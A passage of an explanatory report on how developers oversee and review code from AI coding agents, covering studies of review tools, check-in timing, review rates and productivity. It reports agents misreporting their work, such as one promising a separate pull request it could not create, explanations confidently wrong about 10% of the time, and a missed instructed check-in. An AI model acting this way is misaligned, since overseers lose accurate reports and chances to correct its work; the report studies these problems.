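*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with a similar map. The map sits next to the chat with the agent, has at most about eight boxes, and groups code by what it does. Boxes blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to use the map with the chat and eight others to use only the chat. Everyone had an agent make three successive additions to a Python program, with 15 minutes for each, and then answered questions about the result. While answering, they could look at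 the project but could not ask the agent about it.

| Median result | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Main comprehension score (of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for how parts are related (of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact locations in the code (of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |

The main scores were nearly the same. People with the map seemed to know more about relationships and less about locations, but with 16 participants either difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the gain matters more to a reviewer than the loss, because a reviewer can search for a function's location but not for a connection they have never thought of. Only the difference in pace is statistically clear in the table, and the researchers had not planned that comparison.

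All 48 attempts at the tasks passed their tests, yet the typical participant in each group earned only a little more than a third of the points for features they had just directed an agent to build. The map didn't make people check much either. After the agent's changes updated it, its users looked at an affected part before their next request in only 9 of 19 cases. All eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

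Chou and colleagues suggest displaying such a map beside the diff during code review, but they didn't test this. In the shop example, the map might help with the refund problem if an arrow connected refunds to the orders that now contain discounts, though the reviewer would still have to wonder why the refunds box had *not* changed. The map would do little for the problem of the discount code that gets used up on a €20 order, because both additions could easily sit inside a single box called "Checkout".

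### Reading from the overview to the risky lines

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, and Lund University have proposed a whole procedure for reviewing large generated changes. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, divide the review into three levels:

1. The reviewer starts with an overview. This can be a diagram of the program's structure or data flow, or a guided tour in which a language model explains the change and the reasons for it.
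2. They move on to the files, which carry risk ratings. A file or line that has rarely changed in the project's history counts as riskier to modify. A separate AI "judge" also marks possible problems in red or yellow.
3. They read the code in "chunks". A chunk is the smallest group of changes that can be applied together without breaking compilation or the tests, and the display links it to the relevant part of the prompt.

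A chunk resembles a testable increment, but the software extracts it from a finished change and nobody has to specify its intended behaviour. Stacked pull requests are the closest thing in existing tools.

In explaining the reasoning behind the procedure, Heander and colleagues challenge the emphasis on comprehension. When a colleague writes code, the reviewer knows roughly what that person is good at and can ask about the parts that look odd. An agent presents easy and difficult parts with the same apparent confidence, so the reviewer has to read everything closely or guess where to look. They conclude that the central problem is "trust calibration", which means putting effort where the risk is. In their view, people using a tool that improves only comprehension could still skim dangerous lines because they are busy studying harmless ones.

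The evidence for making trust the central problem is mixed. Seventeen practitioners wrote down the difficulties they had with generated code and voted on how serious these were. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". But their notes mentioned broken code 13 times and misunderstood intentions 8 times, and lack of trust itself only 5 times. The researchers set the first two aside because they thought these were better addressed during code generation. Reviewers also need to understand a system to judge the risk of changing it. For example, a change to order totals looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know how the shop handles refunds.

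Seven of the 17 practitioners came back to sketch possible tools, and the researchers turned the sketches into a prototype. They then surveyed people who had watched an animated demonstration of the prototype but hadn't used it. The researchers discarded 54 of the 97 responses because they appeared to be AI-generated, which left 43. On a scale from 1 to 5, the overview averaged 3.50, the file level 3.69 and the chunks 3.91. Of the 43 respondents, 63% expected to spend less effort on reviews than with their current tools, and 52% expected to spend less effort deciding what to trust.

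The survey measured whether respondents liked the idea. About a third of them had taken part in the earlier workshops, which probably raised the ratings. Reviewers who like chunks might not find more defects with them, since di Biase and colleagues' participants also saw the advantage of separate changes but found no more defects. Nobody has yet used the prototype to review real code, and how the risk ratings, the AI judge and the reading order affect missed defects is unknown. JetBrains presented the work in October 2026 and, according to ITmedia, said that no existing tool enforces or even suggests this reading order.

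The risk ratings could easily mislead. In the shop, the line that adds up an order may not have changed for years, so it would rightly be rated risky based on its history. But the refund function would get no rating because it isn't part of the change. If the judge, which is also a language model, misreads "valid until 31 December" in the same way as the agent did, it will rate the faulty expiry rule green, and the reviewer will spend their time elsewhere. A fair test would plant defects in both the green and red parts of a change and count how many people miss in each.

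## Supervising agents and reviewing their code in practice

Developers supervise coding agents every day, mostly using habits they worked out themselves. When Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers in 2024 and 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. Supervision may take up part of the time saved.

### Four kinds of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents regularly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers, so the results may reflect that company's habits, although the other five described similar experiences. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight:

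- Prior limits. Before giving the agent a task, developers restrict what it may do. Some list files that it must never delete or maintain a file of standing instructions about the project. Others just use the default settings.
- Joint planning. The developer and the agent settle on an approach before the agent writes any code. Developers question the proposed design, break the task into pieces and sometimes write the crucial few lines themselves.
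- Live monitoring. Developers follow the agent's actions or its stated reasoning as it works, and stop it if it goes off course.
- Review afterwards. Developers read the diff, run tests or try the feature, and then fix what is wrong or send it back to the agent.

Dividing work into testable increments is part of joint planning. One developer described cutting tasks into chunks that have few side effects and are "testable independently", which is very close to the definition used here. Another explained that with a small task, the agent makes fewer decisions without knowing the rest of the application.

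Working in small increments may also have reduced live monitoring, which was rare. Most participants never actively followed an agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks finished so quickly that people could glance at the screen or go straight to the result. If so, programmers who work in increments lose the chance to learn from watching the agent write.

It isn't clear how much people lose by not watching the agent work, because watching has its own problems. One developer estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions are wrong about 10% of the time, and said they sound just as confident when wrong. Another found that redirecting an agent halfway through a task didn't work, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

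How closely people reviewed the code depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues rely on this person to know exactly how the code works when they make decisions in meetings. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

### Shortcuts in review

Many of the 17 developers used shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's work. Some checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some relied on the tests, and one argued that if people could guarantee the test cases, nobody would need to look at the source code. Others skimmed the code, including one who looked through the function names and inputs before submitting it and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary.

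When the work was unfamiliar, developers tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Neither reading every line nor making diffs smaller can make up for missing general skill.

Another participant gave two different agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more when they agreed. That is reasonable only if the agents don't misread the request in the same way.

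Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can follow, not as laziness. That seems a fair description of why developers use them. But we can't learn from the interviews how many defects each shortcut lets through, so they are a poor basis for deciding which shortcuts are acceptable.

### Reading the code again after every correction

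The developers described two main obstacles to reviewing an agent's work. One was that they were unfamiliar with the code. A participant who wanted to change something as small as a font size first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code, because in effect somebody else had written it. This fits the web game experiment, in which participants who used the agent knew less about their own programs.

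The other obstacle was having to review the code again after every correction. Only two of the 17 developers seem to have raised it. An agent that fixes one problem may also change other parts of the code, sometimes for no good reason, so the developer feels obliged to review it all again.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in the most detail in *The Work Behind Delegation*. They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. In the combined diagram, a developer who finds a problem can either prompt the agent again, which leads back to monitoring and then review, or correct the code by hand and go straight back to review. Developers made corrections by hand when the change was simple or when they expected more prompting to waste time. This also meant they knew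 exactly what they had changed.

Having to reread code after each correction could be one of the better arguments for testable increments. Suppose the 600-line discount feature needs three corrections. A programmer who reviews the one-shot version, and rereads all of it after each correction, reads 2,400 lines. With six increments of 100 lines, and the corrections in three different increments, they read 600 lines and reread 300, or 900 in total. For *n* lines, *c* corrections and *m* increments of equal size, the programmer reads *n*(1 + *c*) lines without increments and *n*(1 + *c*/*m*) with them.

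This saving assumes that each correction stays within its own increment, but a fix to the €30 minimum may well alter the code that applies the discount. It also assumes that the programmer of the one-shot version rereads everything, which many people won't do. They can instead compare the agent's last two versions and read only the differences. That would reveal any unnecessary edits, but they would still have to judge whether the fix works with the hundreds of unchanged lines.

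### Attention during a task

Even a programmer who means to review carefully may run out of attention. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files. The engineers' professional experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten.

At the start, all four studied the prompt, and three read the agent's plan carefully while the fourth skimmed it. While the agent worked, two looked around the room, and another responded to its output with the remark that became the paper's title. At the end they mostly checked that the new Excel file looked right. The researchers then took the code away and asked about it. None knew how many functions the script had. Two understood what the first function did, and two could adequately analyse how the code would handle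 unusual cases.

A study of four people doing one task can't show that attention generally declines. The participants had little reason to stay interested, because the researchers supplied the prompt and nobody was going to use the script. Checking the output is also a sensible way to test a one-off script. The number of functions matters little because a reviewer can count them.

The order in which attention faded is still worrying, because a plan that says "refuse expired codes" looks correct even if the agent is about to reverse the rule, and that mistake becomes visible only in the tests or the finished code. The one engineer who noticed a problem in the output kept prompting the agent until it was fixed. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were likewise better at catching a silent defect straight after a visible failure, so agents that fail less often will give people fewer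 reminders to check the code.

Park and colleagues' participants also looked away while their agents worked, often deliberately. They insisted on a separate "Wait" stage in the diagram because they didn't consider waiting to be monitoring. One used the time to plan the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Park and colleagues then read developers' discussions on Reddit and found people putting extra effort into planning so that they would have less to supervise later. One wrote pseudocode, a rough outline of the program, for the agent to fill in, partly to be sure of knowing the codebase's design. This kind of planning gives developers some understanding before the agent starts, much like answering Aporia's questions did.

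### What users do in recorded sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to let a tool log their work with coding agents in public projects. Unlike interviews and observation, the logs don't depend on what people say or do in front of a researcher. They contain more than 229,000 prompts, and the tool links each session to the code the developer eventually committed (saved to the project's history). The developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

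A turn is one prompt and everything the agent does in response. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they pushed back in their next prompt by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. A language model labelled this pushback, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value. The agents involved the user much less often. Claude Code, which accounts for most of the data, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

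Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed. These made up 41% of sessions, and users pushed back about as often in them as in the others. This is evidence that vibe coders don't passively accept whatever the agent produces.

But programmers can push back without reviewing any code, for example by trying a discount code, seeing that the total is still €55 and typing "doesn't work". The logs record what people typed but not whether they read the code. A prompt that mentions a particular line suggests that the user has read it, but a user who doesn't comment on the code may have read the diff and found nothing wrong, or may never have opened it.

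The timing of interruptions is more informative. Leaving planning mode was the agent's last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, but it makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. People therefore step in disproportionately often when the agent has finished a plan and is about to write code, probably in part because agents tend to pause there for approval. This agrees with the other evidence that people attend to the plan, and catching a misunderstanding at that point wastes little work.

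Most turns were also short. With Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and 90% took less than a minute and a half, although one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Measured in time, most of these developers already work in small steps. Those steps may not be testable increments, because a turn can end without any expected behaviour or test.

### When an agent should stop and ask

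Programmers start approving without thinking when agents check in too often, but with too few check-ins they find out about a mistake only after the agent has built more code on top of it.

The amount of code built on a mistake is easy to calculate for the discount feature. Suppose the agent makes one wrong assumption, equally likely in any of the six increments, and the programmer notices it at the next check-in. With a check-in after every increment, the agent builds no further increments on the mistake. With one after every third increment, it builds one more on average, and with a single check-in at the end, it builds two and a half, or about 250 lines. The effect of frequent check-ins on attention is harder to quantify because it depends on how quickly people stop reading. If they start clicking "yes" without reading after the second check-in, six check-ins are hardly better than two.

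Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, asked 21 software engineers about this problem. All but one had at least eight years of programming experience, and all but one used coding agents at least weekly. Their most common concerns were:

| Concern | Engineers (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Subtle bugs that pass review | 13 |
| Losing their own understanding of the codebase | 12 |
| Security vulnerabilities | 10 |
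| The agent using outdated or incorrect context | 9 |

More frequent checking might reduce the first two, but few of these engineers seemed to want it. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. A testable increment would make a good milestone, because the engineer can try a new behaviour and look at a test. An agent that asks permission for each command may interrupt when there is nothing meaningful to judge.

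Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that adjusts how often it asks for approval. The developer can set fixed rules, such as a folder the agent must never change. For everything else, a simple statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size and type of the change and how often the developer has approved or rejected similar ones. In their demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but the agent lists them for inspection afterwards. It stops to ask only when the score is below 0.20. The model updates after each decision the developer makes.

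Hedwig was tested only on simulated developers. A "cautious" one had rejected every change to the program's interfaces, data structures and configuration, and a "permissive" one had approved almost everything. Hedwig then worked on two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with written instructions describing each developer. Another AI model judged which operations deserved a check-in.

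| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig checked in too often, while Claude Code failed to raise two changes that it was instructed to raise. Shukla and colleagues argue that a missed check-in does more harm than an unnecessary one, which takes about two seconds. That is true for any single check-in, but people also stop reading them when many are unnecessary. Each result comes from a single run, and no human developer took part, so we don't know whether Hedwig's timing would help anyone catch a mistake.

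The design also has a weakness that a test with simulated developers can't reveal. Hedwig treats approvals as a sign of trust, so it would check in less with a developer who approves everything without reading, just when they need more prompting. Shukla and colleagues provide some protection, because Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes and still asks about some structural changes whatever the history. But an approval rate of 90% is enough for it to treat the developer as preferring fewer check-ins. Its 13 features also include the agent's own confidence, which isn't much use if agents are as confident when they are wrong as the participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found.

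Check-ins on safe changes could also be worthwhile for the 12 engineers who feared losing their understanding of the codebase, because each one gives them an occasion to read the code. A tool that asks only about risky actions would remove those occasions.

### Review by someone else

A second reviewer sees the pull request but none of this supervision, and their comments leave a public record. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. People reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 of these conversations, compared with 116,874 for code from human accounts. In nearly all the others, an AI tool reviewed a person's code.

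Conversations about agents' code had 11.8% more comments than those about people's code, but this is weak evidence that agents' code takes more effort to review. The difference is small, an average of about 1.97 comments instead of 1.76, and the count includes the agents' own replies. Agents reply readily, while a human author may fix the problem without replying. Two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued after the reviewer's first comments, while about half of those about people's code had more than one comment.

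Some of the longer conversations clearly wasted people's time. In one, which went on for 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request, and the agent said it would. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent said it couldn't create one.

Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of the conversations about people's code led to a related change, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. This gap of 30 percentage points exaggerates the difference, because the 17.5% counts only conversations that ended in a change right after the reviewer's first comments, and two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued past that point. Of the third that ended there, about half led to a change, close to the figure for people's code. But the rate of changes fell in later rounds, so long conversations with an agent may well be less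 productive.

A less prominent result may matter more for comprehension. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. When they reviewed agents' code, only 17% were. Reviewers may have given up on asking agents why they did something. Or many of them may have already known the purpose of the change because they had assigned the task themselves. On GitHub, an agent can open a pull request under its own name, so the person who comments on it may be the programmer who directed the agent. Zhong and colleagues sort conversations by account, so they don't distinguish that programmer from an independent reviewer. Sorting by account also means that code a person generated with AI and submitted under their own name counts as human-written.

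Two trials at Meta provide firmer evidence about reviewers' time because they were randomized. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and suggests a patch, a small piece of code that would address it. The programmer who submitted the change can then accept the patch. In the first trial, in October and November 2024, both the programmer and the reviewer saw the suggestions. In the second, which followed immediately, reviewers had to click to see them.

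| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time waiting for or under review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Total time until the change was closed | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

Engineers said they felt they had to check the patches before approving a change. That was a poor use of their time, because authors applied only about a fifth of the patches they saw. Once the tool hid the patches from reviewers by default, the delay disappeared, and authors accepted about as many as before.

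Maddila and colleagues call the second version "safe" only in the sense that it didn't slow reviews down. They didn't count defects in the patches that authors accepted. Reviewers in the first trial may have caught some bad patches before the author applied them, or the time they spent may have made no difference. Accepting a patch creates a new version of the change, so a reviewer who reads that version closely can still see the patch.

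In general, people feel responsible for any generated code a tool shows them, and reviewing it takes time. A tool can save that time by showing them less code, but whether this is an improvement depends on what they would have found in the code they no longer see.

### How often a person still reviews

Some changes no longer get a human review. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* describes a study of one mid-sized company that Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford researchers published in July 2026. As agents opened more of the company's pull requests, the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

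The share of changes without any human review therefore almost tripled, from 11% to 32%. People may still have reviewed more pull requests than before. If the total grew by more than 31%, the 68% reviewed afterwards would outnumber the 89% reviewed earlier. Which changes they stopped reviewing also matters. Skipping the review of a spelling correction does no harm, but skipping the review of a change to how the shop calculates refunds might.

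AI review doesn't seem to replace everything human reviewers do. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect, and almost none were questions about what the code was for. Project members adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggested edits, compared with 56.5% of those from people. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code. These figures cover reviews up to November 2025, and newer models probably do better. But if one agent writes a change, another reviews it and nobody asks why it exists, no person comes to understand it, even if both agents do their work well.

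In open-source projects, the trend seems to go the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can reverse depending on how reviews are counted. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had called the agent; the comparable figure for human-written pull requests is 21.5%. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

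The second way of counting is better for this report. The directing programmer may know the code fairly well, but they also share any misunderstanding that went into the prompt. A shopkeeper who didn't think of refunds when asking for discount codes is unlikely to think of them an hour later when approving the result. More reviews by directing programmers would still be better than no review, but they wouldn't add a second person's judgment.

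More reviews also don't necessarily mean better ones. Yu and others, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that individual reviewers of agents' code approve more and comment less over time. More pull requests could be getting a review while each review becomes more of a formality. Reviewers may also be approving more and commenting less because they have correctly learned that the agents they work with are reliable.

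### Defects that get through

These records show how long reviews take, how many comments people write and what they approve, but not how many defects reviewers miss. Suppose that at each of two companies, reviewers reject 100 of 1,000 pull requests, and every rejection is justified. If the first company had 125 defective pull requests, its reviewers missed 25, and if the second had 400, its reviewers missed 300. Both companies would still have a 90% approval rate, and their review times and numbers of comments could also be identical.

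Baumann and colleagues come closest to counting the security problems that got past developers. They ran Semgrep, which scans code for known security problems, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings. Developers had already decided to keep the committed code, so any checking they did came before the scan.

| Who wrote the committed code | New security warnings per 1,000 added lines |
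|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 |
| People and the agent | 0.15 |
| The agent, more than 99% | 0.47 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many Semgrep warnings per line as human-only ones. This could mean that agents write less secure code, that people check it less carefully, or that vibe coding is more common in the kinds of program that trigger the most warnings. Warnings can also be false alarms, and a scanner doesn't check whether code applies business rules, such as discounts, correctly.

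The rate for all commits together is another reason for caution. It is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If it pools all the lines, vibe-coded commits can account for at most about 6% of them, even though 41% of sessions were vibe coding. The other commits must therefore add far more lines, perhaps including data files or copied libraries in which a scanner finds little. Such files would lower the other commits' rate even if nobody had written or reviewed the code more carefully.

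Researchers can count missed defects more directly by starting from later bug fixes. For each fix, they find the change that last touched the faulty lines and look up who reviewed it, how long the review took and whether an agent wrote the code. This would work for a reversed expiry rule, because the fix would edit a line that came in with the discount feature. It would fail for the refund problem, because the fix goes into the refund function, whose lines may be years old, and the method could trace the defect to a change made long before the shop had discounts. The method is most likely to pick the wrong change for defects that a reviewer can find only by knowing the surrounding code.

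## When review time cancels the time saved

An assistant saves time overall only if it cuts writing time by more than it adds in prompting, waiting, checking and correcting. Suppose a programmer needs four hours to write the discount feature by hand, and a colleague then reviews it in half an hour. With an agent, the programmer spends half an hour on prompts and two and a half hours checking and correcting the result. The colleague then needs an hour and a half to review it, because the change is longer and nobody knows it well. Either way, the feature takes four and a half hours of people's time.

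Someone who stopped timing at the agent's first draft would report that the agent had cut the work from four hours to half an hour. Productivity studies disagree partly because they stop timing at different points.

### What counts as faster

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical paper used about five. For the 27 papers that set out to study productivity itself, they sorted each result by its direction and by the kind of evidence behind it:

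| Kind of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's impressions | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measurements | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |
| Tendencies that the papers describe in words | 54 | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Statistically tested results | 76 | 54% | 32% | 13% |

The first two rows cover all 167 results, and the last two sort most of the same results differently. In both cases, the looser kind of evidence is more favorable to the assistants. Part of this may come from how researchers word their questions. Wittig and colleagues point out that disagreeing with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean either that someone noticed no change or that they became slower.

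These are counts, so a 2% gain weighs as much as a 50% gain, and one paper can contribute several results. We can't use them to estimate how much time assistants save, but they do suggest where the savings stop. Nearly all the results about time were positive, and the main exceptions were the time until somebody reviews or approves a pull request and the time until it is merged. For the time to review or approval, one study found a significant increase, one a significant decrease and one no significant change.

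METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI helped experienced developers work faster on their own open-source projects. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, although the developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive. METR timed whole tasks, so any time spent prompting and checking counted against the time saved on writing code.

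The trial took place in the spring of 2025, so the 19% slowdown applies to the tools of that time. No equally firm figure exists for today's agents. According to Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, METR's later estimates could not reliably establish how much developers now gain. The finding that developers misjudged how the tools affected their speed probably holds up better today than the slowdown itself, because a stronger agent doesn't make people better at guessing how long they would have taken without it.

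### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages, from lines of code to releases, which are published versions of a program. They dated each developer's first use of an AI tool from Microsoft's records and from traces in public projects, such as an instruction file for Claude Code. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier and compared how the output of the two changed.

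Drawing the control group from a year earlier avoids filling it with undetected AI users, but anything else that changed between the two years could bias the estimate. A large bias of this kind is less likely because adopters and their matches followed parallel trends in the weeks before adoption.

The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request.

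| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Added together, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Press reports quote different columns of the paper's results. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives 741% more code and 20% more releases, the figures for interactive agents alone. The paper's summary gives the last column's figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) mentions more than 500,000 developers, about five times the number in the paper.

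The last column needs some care because it adds up estimates from different groups of adopters, some from 2022 and some from 2025. The 180% for commits also includes autonomous agents, while the 30% for releases leaves them out because they can't publish a release themselves. Without autonomous agents, commits still rise by 145%, far more than the 30% for releases.

Some of that drop may come from comparing different people. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published at least one in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of the adopters behind the interactive-agent estimates. Releases also vary in size. A version with ten new features and a version that corrects a spelling mistake each count as one release. If developers now put more into each version, a 30% rise in releases understates the increase in what they deliver.

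The commit figures probably overstate the change in total output, for a different reason. They average each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% from an average of 0.4 a week among the least active quarter of developers, and 62% from an average of 20.7 among the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier commits gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, instead of 109%.

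A real effect remains after these corrections. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters ended up making 23% more commits, so a burst of enthusiasm around adoption can't explain most of the gain from agents.

Demirer and colleagues infer a human bottleneck from the way the percentages shrink, but they don't measure review time. Review is only one of the human tasks between writing code and releasing it. People also have to decide what to build, combine the pieces and try out the result. The narrowing continues after release, where faster code review would not help. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise.

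### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues summarise the shrinking gains with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Here the inputs are the output of the previous stage, which AI can multiply, and the human effort that turns it into the output of the next stage. At an elasticity of zero, the two combine only in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra human effort. At a very high elasticity, code could replace almost all of that effort. A value of 0.25 is close to fixed proportions.

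A small example makes this concrete. Let *A* be the amount of code that comes in, *H* the human effort and *Y* the finished output, with all three equal to 1 before AI arrives. If both inputs have the same weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

*Y* = (0.5*A*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Now suppose AI raises *A* to 2.8, the paper's 180% increase in commits, and *H* stays at 1:

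1. 2.8³ is about 21.95, so the first term falls from 0.5 to 0.5 / 21.95 = 0.023.
2. The second term is still 0.5, and the sum is 0.523.
3. *Y* is the cube root of 1 / 0.523, which is 1.24.

Output rises by 24%. If *A* grew without limit, the first term would vanish, and *Y* would approach the cube root of 2, or 1.26. In this example, more code can't raise output by more than 26% unless people put in more effort.

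The equal weights are an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple. Demirer and colleagues' calibration gives the incoming work a weight of 0.75 and human effort a weight of 0.25. With those weights, the same increase in *A* raises output by 52%, and the ceiling is 59%. These gains are much larger than with equal weights, but they apply to only one of the five stages code must pass through to become a release.

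The five stages are easy to chain together. If *G* is the factor by which output has grown at one stage, the factor at the next stage is (0.75*G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code, this produces the following gains:

| Stage | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
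| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The model fits well except for pull requests, but the researchers chose the elasticity and the weight to match these same five numbers, so the fit isn't an independent test. Interactive agents are a better test. In the model, a tool that only writes code would raise releases by less than 10%, even if it wrote an infinite amount. Interactive agents raised them by 20%. Either the calibration from 2022 doesn't carry over to agents, or agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the model also predicts far too few files, commits and pull requests for these agents.

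The ceiling also depends on people putting in the same effort as before. The researchers hold effort fixed to keep the mathematics manageable, but they acknowledge that developers would shift some of their time. Once code is abundant, output grows almost in proportion to human effort. In the example with equal weights, raising *H* by 14% while *A* is at 2.8 lifts the total gain from 24% to 41%.

The model has a separate term for reviewing what an AI produces at any one stage, and the AI's output counts only up to the amount that people have reviewed. If a reviewer has three hours and can check 200 lines an hour, 600 generated lines are useful and another 2,000 add nothing. An organisation's verification capacity is the amount of work its people can check competently, which depends on the hours they have and the lines they can check in an hour. Comprehension could affect productivity through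 review speed, because someone who already knows the shop's refund function doesn't have to spend the first half hour finding it.

Some companies ship code that nobody has reviewed. Skipping review can let them release more often, which looks like a productivity gain when productivity is measured by the number of releases, even if the defects show up a month later.

### Slower reviews at 700 companies

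Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University (2026) studied review more directly. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they used data from Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineering work, on more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. They worked out when each company began using AI agents, then compared changes at companies that had just adopted them with changes at companies that adopted them at other times.

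| Measure | Change after a company adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from submitting a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Rate of completing tasks and features | No significant change |

The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes almost doubled. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* puts the average time to merge at 7.03 days before agents and 10.48 days after. (TechRadar's opening list attaches the 49% to comments, but its own text gives 35% for those, like the other accounts.)

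When more pull requests arrive and each stays open longer, the queue grows for both reasons. By Little's law, when work flows steadily, the number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. With 23% more pull requests, each open 49% longer on average, the queue grows by a factor of 1.23 × 1.49, or about 1.83. A company that used to have 100 pull requests open on a typical day would now have about 183.

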